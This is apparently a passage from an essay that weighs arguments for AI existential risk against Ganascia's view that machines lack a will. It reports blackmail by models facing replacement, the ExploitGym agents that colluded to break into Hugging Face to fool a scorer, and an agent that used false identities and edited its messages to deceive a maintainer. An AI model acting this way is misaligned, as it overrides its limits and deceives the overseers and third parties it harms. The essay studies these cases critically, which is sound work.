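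| 2. They have strong incentives to do so. | 80% | No change, because customers pay for results |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use. | 40% | No change, because the difficulty comes from giving machines the right objectives |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | No change |
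| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | No change, because it depends on the machines' abilities and people's resistance |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 95% | Perhaps slightly higher |

Multiplying the estimates gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

Only the last premise clearly depends on whether machines have inner lives. Carlsmith leaves a 5% chance that losing power to machines would not be a catastrophe, partly because the machines might be conscious and have good lives. Ganascia denies that machines can feel anything. If he is right, that reason no longer holds, and the 95% estimate for this premise should rise. Even raising it to 100% would increase the overall risk estimate only slightly, to 5.4%.

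The total would be much lower if machines reliably pursued the objectives people intended. If the third estimate fell from 40% to 4%, for example, the total would fall to about 0.5%. Ganascia believes that machines stay under human objectives, but this does not follow from their lack of a will. The boat in the lagoon had no will, yet it did something its trainers had not intended. To support his belief, he would need evidence about how well engineers can specify and test objectives, which is a different subject from the one he uses Pascal and Kant to discuss.

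Carlsmith raised his 5% estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. Multiplying a chain of guesses can also make the estimate too low, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so each extra step pulls the result down.

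### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make an argument that comes much closer to Ganascia's political fears. They think that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any machine scheming to take it. In outline, they argue:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
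2. People influence them by voting and spending, and also because none of them can function without human work.
3. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. People who lose influence over one system find it harder to correct the others.
6. In the end, people could be unable to command resources or affect what happens to them.

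In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Someone can buy a coffee every morning because she earns money and because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it. If AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply, firms that keep human workers will lose business to firms that don't. Unless governments redistribute the profits, most people will have less to spend, and companies will have less reason to produce what those people want.

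Governments similarly depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and his co-authors note that rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and used automated police could also become less responsive. Norway is a partial counterexample. It has earned vast sums from oil and remains one of the world's strongest democracies, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily.

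The process could stop at what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable, perhaps on a guaranteed income, but no longer decide much. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until many cannot meet their basic needs. Only the absolute version directly threatens human survival, though Kulveit and colleagues regard even comfortable powerlessness as an enormous loss.

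None of this requires a machine to have a will. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and attributes it to many agents, with no single one causing a defining event. The argument does require machines to become better and cheaper than people at most kinds of work, and Ganascia already accepts much of that. It doesn't depend on Moore's law or an intelligence explosion.

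Ganascia has warned for years that digital companies are taking over the work of the state, but he blames particular people, such as Altman and Musk. In Kulveit's account, replacing those two would change little, because a rival would push aside any executive who refused to hand decisions to AI. The owners might eventually lose power as well. Ganascia's remedy is to give citizens and democratic states more control over the companies, but a state that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to take their side.

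Ganascia's complaint that prophecies leave people nothing to decide is more useful here. The philosopher Petr Jedlička develops a similar objection in detail in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include plenty of feedback that worsens the problem but none that restrains it. People who see their jobs and votes losing value may strike, riot, or elect governments that restrict AI. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

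Jedlička also thinks the mere expectation of a technological singularity could cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a social singularity. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing all withdraw their money and so make it fail. So even a forecast with no scientific basis could have serious effects, which gives Ganascia another reason to oppose it.

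Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but answer that they might not manage to, because companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence politics and public opinion. They also call for research and new policies, so they do not treat the outcome as settled. As their critics rightly note, they write more about how resistance could fail than how it could succeed. But resistance would have to last a long time and work in many countries at once, and Jedlička's historical examples do not show that it would.

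### Misuse

The argument from misuse assumes that AI gives more people the means to cause mass harm, that a few of them will try, and that safeguards will sometimes fail. It needs no premise about machines' goals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes biological and chemical weapons as a particular concern.

In a 2022 experiment, Fabio Urbina and colleagues used a drug-design program that normally penalised toxic molecules. When they made it reward toxicity instead, it proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including a known nerve agent. The researchers did not make any of them, and turning a design into a weapon would take much more work. But the program followed its users' instructions, as Ganascia says machines do, and the danger came from those instructions.

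The risk depends heavily on how many people know how to make a dangerous virus. If a thousand people could make one, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, there would be an average of one attempt every thousand years. If AI raised the number to a million people with the same chance of trying, there would be an average of one a year.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, lists malicious use as one of three broad kinds of risk, alongside malfunctions and wider effects on society. It notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Failing to rule this out is weaker evidence than showing that a model would enable a novice to succeed. The risk is also one of catastrophe more than extinction, since even a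 terrible pandemic would probably leave many survivors.

Ganascia could accept all of this. When Visionary Marketing suggested that harmful human intelligence is more dangerous than the pseudo-intelligence of machines, he replied "Absolutely!", and the interview ends with the novelist Ray Bradbury's line "I'm not afraid of robots, I'm afraid of people". He can still say that machines themselves pose no existential threat, but this is much less reassuring than it sounds, because it leaves out what people might do with them.

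Misuse also creates a difficulty for his politics. An obvious way to keep dangerous models from terrorists is to let only a few closely supervised companies hold them. That would give more power to the people he most distrusts. Spreading the technology widely would weaken those companies but put it within reach of more attackers. He says we should fear the owners, but that does not settle whether concentrated power or wider access is worse.

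### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the strongest modern case for Ganascia's conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expect it to transform society over decades, as electricity did.

They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Progress in the laboratory can be very fast while adoption stays slow. Factory owners took about forty years to benefit fully from electric power, because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Hospitals and power stations have good reasons to adopt AI even more slowly, because mistakes there can kill people.

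Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A program may plan very well and still be unable to do much, because people decide which accounts, machines and networks it can use. Engineers already have many ways to limit a system, such as granting it only the permissions it needs, monitoring it, and using circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. On this view, the coffee robot is an unlikely route to disaster, because a machine that took instructions so literally would fail at small tasks and nobody would put it in charge of large ones.

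This is a direct answer to Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises. If good engineering and slow adoption cut each of those three estimates in half, the total would fall to an eighth of its original value:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.325 × 0.20 × 0.95 ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%

The halving is only an illustration, but it shows that someone can reject most of Carlsmith's conclusion without mentioning wills or consciousness.

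Ganascia treats human control as a consequence of what a machine is, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think engineers, companies and governments have to achieve it. Their view is easier to test, because one can check whether organisations limit their systems and whether the limits hold. It also gives people something to do, which fits Ganascia's wish that they take responsibility for technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends heavily on people being careful. Carlsmith expects some developers to be much less cautious than others, and thinks their success would put pressure on the rest. A capable system might also behave well during tests because it had worked out that bad behaviour would get it withdrawn. He compares the situation to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus by the 1980s, but governments still have not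 solved the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a deceptive system is an engineering problem like others, and that society has controlled many dangerous technologies fairly well. The two sides probably disagree most about how far that record applies to AI.

### Does talk of goals assume a will?

A defender of Ganascia could also object that the word "goal" changes its meaning halfway through these arguments. At first, saying that a chess program has the goal of winning is a short way to describe its calculations. Proponents then add that anything with a goal will protect it, and conclude that the machine will fight whoever tries to switch it off. "Goal" now means something the machine holds on to in every situation, which is much closer to a will. If so, they have assumed, rather than shown, that the machine has something like a will.

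Carlsmith's language is open to this objection. He writes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but is not "trying" to spread, whereas the machines he fears would be trying to stay in power. He also admits that the ideas of planning and objectives are among the most likely places for his argument to go wrong, because one can use a weak version of these ideas at one step and a strong version at another.

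The chess program helps to separate the two versions. It never resists being turned off because its calculations cover only the pieces and the board, not the power switch, so we don't need a missing will to explain its behavior. A more worrying system would need to have a model of the world that included the switch and to use that model when choosing what to do. Its goal would not need to be permanent, since a single errand is enough in the coffee example. Systems can have these features to different degrees, and researchers can look for them by testing how systems behave.

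The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who infers "it will defend itself" directly from "it has a goal", but it does not show that only a being with a will could do harm by pursuing an objective. To explain what he means by misaligned behaviour, Carlsmith mentions a heat-seeking missile that follows the wrong target. Hardly anyone thinks a missile has a will, but its course still depends on where the target goes.

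The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi shares much of Ganascia's impatience with the singularity. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi (2022) compares it to Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot in orbit around the sun, which nobody has reason to believe in even though it can't be disproved. He says that today's machines have no more intelligence than an abacus, and that adding zeros never produces more than zero. He mocks the idea that a car's skill at parking could grow into a mind.

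But Floridi also holds that AI has separated agency from intelligence, so that machines can now act successfully without understanding anything. If he is right, this weakens his reassurance, because Carlsmith's argument depends on machines that act successfully in pursuit of objectives, whether or not they understand what they are doing. The teapot is a fair reply to someone who says only that a dangerous machine is possible. It is less effective against Carlsmith, who gives reasons to expect companies to build planning systems, chiefly that they would be useful.

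### An outside assessment

Swoboda and colleagues examined three popular arguments against worrying about existential risk from AI, by which they mean human extinction. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the group is not entirely neutral. Each argument resembles something Ganascia has said, though none is the claim that machines have no will.

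The closest argument has been called the argument from human frailty. On this view, AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as greed and carelessness, and since we have other reasons to reduce those failings, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which machines take control.

They reply that the premise is either doubtful or true only by definition. Several research groups could each work responsibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combined their results. If this counts as a human failing because the groups failed to coordinate, then so does every accident with any technology, and the premise gives no practical guidance. People might also have to study scenarios of machine control to learn which human failings matter most.

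Ganascia's warning about owners has the same weakness, because danger from the owners does not rule out danger from their machines. If Altman is as dazzled by AI as Ganascia says, he is the sort of person who might release a badly tested system. Reckless and unaccountable owners would make Carlsmith's fourth premise more likely to be true, so the political danger Ganascia describes can add to the technical danger he dismisses.

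Another argument is that people will have many chances to stop before disaster. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Ganascia similarly told Visionary Marketing that machines must always remain under our will and control. Swoboda and his co-authors agree that choices made before anyone builds a superintelligence matter, but they doubt that later choices would help, because the superintelligence could manipulate people and find its own resources. Their answer assumes a machine far more capable than humans in almost every way. It is less convincing for the weaker systems Carlsmith has in mind, which people might well catch and switch off.

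They also find little support for the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite President Biden's executive order on AI as a sign that politicians still attended to those harms, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, the month their paper appeared. The survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are better evidence for the same conclusion.

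The table compares the four risk arguments with Ganascia's main objections, and with the case for human control that Narayanan and Kapoor have developed.

| Risk argument | Moore's law proves nothing | Machines have no will | The story is a myth that serves its promoters | People can keep control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified goals and instrumental convergence | Does not apply | Fails if planning needs no will | Lowers trust in some who repeat it, but leaves the reasoning intact | Strong if tests reveal bad objectives in time |
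| Carlsmith's power-seeking systems | Could lower confidence in the first premise, but Carlsmith does not rely on it | Leaves the first five premises unchanged and may strengthen the sixth | Lowers trust in company warnings, but leaves the premises intact | The best reply, aimed at the third, fourth and fifth premises |
| Gradual disempowerment | Does not apply, though the argument does need continued progress | Does not apply | Counts against treating the outcome as inevitable | Depends on states that still need their citizens |
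| Misuse by people | Does not apply | Does not apply, since people supply the intention | Does not apply to the attackers, but companies could exaggerate the threat | Partly effective, but may concentrate power in a few companies |

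## Have AI agents acted against their instructions?

Ganascia told Visionary Marketing in 2024 that people need not worry about a machine departing from "a given objective". He offered this as another way of saying that machines have no will that would contradict ours. This treats the claim that machines will not do what people have ruled out as the same as the claim that they have no aims of their own.

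The first claim has turned out to be false. In July 2026 several hundred AI agents, language models that use tools to work through long tasks, broke into a real company's systems while OpenAI was testing them. The evidence fits the second claim much better, because the agents were mostly trying to pass the test.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known controlled experiment came a year earlier. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers. Each model could read a fictional company's emails and send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the model's assigned goal was to promote American industry. The emails revealed that an executive who wanted to change the company's direction was about to replace the model with another AI system, and that he was having an affair.

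Most models used the affair to blackmail him. iAfrica gives these rates:

| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79% |

Each rate comes from 100 runs, so the one-point gap between the first two models is not meaningful. In other scenarios, models leaked defence blueprints to a competitor or cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

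When the researchers removed both the conflict between the model's goal and the company's and the threat of replacement, the harmful behaviour almost disappeared. For some models, though, the threat of replacement alone was enough to cause it. Nobody had told these models to stay in service, so this looks like a simple case of instrumental convergence. Instructions not to use personal information as leverage reduced blackmail but did not end it.

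Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was probably in a test. This comparison groups runs by what the model wrote, so it does not prove that believing the scenario was real made blackmail more likely.

These figures don't show how often an ordinary office assistant would blackmail someone. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's further caveat that the models preferred ethical means when these were available. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside experiments.

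### What the chimpanzees taught

A month later, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) urged caution in interpreting such experiments. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compared research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. They argued that the ape researchers had attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They advised researchers on scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

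In a famous anecdote from that period, Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some sign language, made the signs for "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Admirers thought she had invented a compound word, but she may just have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to do better with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. When he studied the video recordings, he found that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers' signs and asking for food.

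Anthropic's language is open to this criticism. It wrote that the harmful behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of such wording, quotes the passage. VentureBeat also wrote that the systems "deliberately chose harmful actions". The main evidence for these claims is the text the models wrote before acting. But a model trained on a great many stories might write the same text because the emails resemble the first half of a thriller, in which a threatened character has just discovered his enemy's secret.

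The complaint about anecdotes applies less well, since Anthropic reported rates over many runs and compared different conditions. The thriller explanation also doesn't make the behaviour harmless, because a real threat sent from a real email account leaves its victim with the same problem whether or not the model was playing a part. But if models behave badly mainly because a scenario reads like fiction, they should rarely do so in ordinary technical work with no villain and no secret affair. The events of July 2026 were a better test of this.

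### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each of its 898 tasks gave an agent a program with a particular security flaw. The agent had to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves an attack has worked. The instructions made clear that no other method would count. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

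Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, together with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

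According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents had found another way to work out the flags, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained improperly. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer and hoped to find information about it on Hugging Face.

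The investigators examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and counted every motive that appeared in each agent's written reasoning:

| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

They judged that the main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. In its account, OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. Either way, the attack was unnecessary because OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to get around. An agent could have passed just by submitting the flag it had worked out.

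### Did the agents know they were breaking the rules?

The agents often mentioned in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

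Some agents held back. One refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the group whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after a third objected that this would manipulate a real person. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents alerted one.

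The warning from *Lessons from a Chimp* also applies here, because a few striking quotations from millions of lines of text can mislead. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no time to check the table of motives carefully. The attack itself is much less doubtful, because Hugging Face detected it independently before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

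The behaviour seems to have developed in training. OpenAI found one case in which it had asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common as training went on. It had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks they generalised from this to improvising their own channels. Like the game-playing agent that ran past the coin, these models had learned behaviour that fitted their training but that nobody had intended.

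### AISI's count

AISI discovered a similar problem on 28 July. It had given agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, and they had access to the real internet so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
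| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

This is about one run in five for Mythos 5, but the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it left behind. The count therefore doesn't measure how often a fresh copy of Mythos 5 would do the same.

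In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's human maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Scientific American, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

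AISI could not say when the agent realised it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. This uncertainty matters more for blame than for safety, because an agent can still harm a real person it mistakes for a fictional one.

Anthropic had also recently reported incidents. AISI thinks these incidents, together with OpenAI's and its own, suggest the risks are changing. Harm may come from people who misuse public models, but also from capable agents that exceed their authority inside research organisations.

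Only some of these agents strictly disobeyed their instructions. OpenAI's agents had been told which method to use, and many of them recognised that the attack was out of bounds. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. Its agents did something their operators plainly would not have wanted but had not explicitly forbidden. In both cases, an employer would expect a human contractor to know better.

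### Conflict without a will

In the interview, Ganascia's example of a machine that wants things for itself was a car that drives to the cinema when its passenger has asked for the beach. OpenAI's agents were more like a car that heads for the beach as asked but drives through someone's house to get there, doing something terrible that the passenger never wanted.

His phrase "a given objective" can refer to the purpose of a test or to passing it. OpenAI wanted to learn whether its models could exploit particular flaws, but an agent passed the test by submitting the right flag. The agents mistakenly thought that breaking into Hugging Face could help them pass, but doing so made the result useless as a measurement. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", while the technical report describes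 them as a by-product of attempts to solve the evaluations. Both descriptions are correct, because the first refers to the test's purpose and the second to passing it.

The evidence shows that machines have acted against what people wanted, but not that they have a will in Ganascia's sense, which would require them to choose their own ends. Similarly, if an employee commits a crime to achieve an employer's goal, the crime doesn't show that the employee chose the goal.

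This explanation fits two features of the Hugging Face case less well. The first is that some agents put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others. One agent with plenty of computing time left agreed to end its run early so that the group could learn how the scorer worked, and wrote that the sacrifice was "rational". Its instructions were to solve its own task, so helping the group was not a means to that end.

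This is the best evidence in the reports for an aim that nobody assigned. But the agent also wrote that its own chances were perhaps already close to zero, since it thought the scorer would reject it anyway. OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate, which could explain why it helped other agents when it had little to lose. If the aim came from training in this way, neither the machine nor its developers chose it.

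The agents also made their own rules. They agreed that an agent could "own" a piece of shared work, that others could veto a risky step, and that everyone should stop when someone called a hold. Autonomy originally meant living under one's own laws, and no human had given the agents these rules. Once, an agent noticed that another agent's file had disappeared. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only when nobody objected.

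That is striking technical autonomy, but the rules were there to help the agents cheat on a test. Kant's free person follows a rule because he accepts it as binding, even when breaking it would serve him better. The agents had a mixed record of following theirs. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and then went ahead.

An agent would show stronger evidence of a will if it kept pursuing a goal after its task was over and neither its instructions nor its training could explain why. The reports contain nothing like this. Such a case would also be hard to recognise, because developers do not know everything their models learned in training.

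### What a defender of Ganascia can still say

A defender could first point to the people who ran these tests. OpenAI set tasks that could not be solved, removed safeguards and let models run for days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test that were already exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After a more serious compromise in early July, the company made some repairs and restarted its cyber evaluations within two days.

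AISI made mistakes too. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the agent could solve the challenge only by going beyond its limits. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked, and the institute admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Anthropic built its blackmail scenario deliberately. On this view, the machines did what badly designed tests encouraged them to do, which supports Ganascia's advice to watch the people in charge.

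There is also evidence that better instructions help. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and software that customers use could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI produced this figure itself and has an interest in reassuring its customers. But if the figure is right, the behaviour depends heavily on conditions that people control, which would be surprising if the model had a settled purpose of its own.

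Finally, a defender could point out that nobody found any malice, so the attack can be explained without imagining a machine that hates people or wants to rule them. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's report on the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

These replies defend Ganascia's view of what machines are, but they give much less support to his reassurance. Human error does not explain everything, since AISI found that agents in some runs exceeded their limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. People will also keep making mistakes. If a machine stays within its limits only when its task is possible, its instructions are complete and someone is watching, there is reason to worry about what it might do, even if it never wants anything. One of the investigators called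 the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

The incidents also complicate his advice to fear the owners instead. OpenAI's managers did not order an attack on Hugging Face, and they learned of their agents' part in it four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Ganascia can fairly hold them responsible for carelessness. But he warned of owners who would use obedient machines to extend their power, and these owners did not know what their machines were doing.
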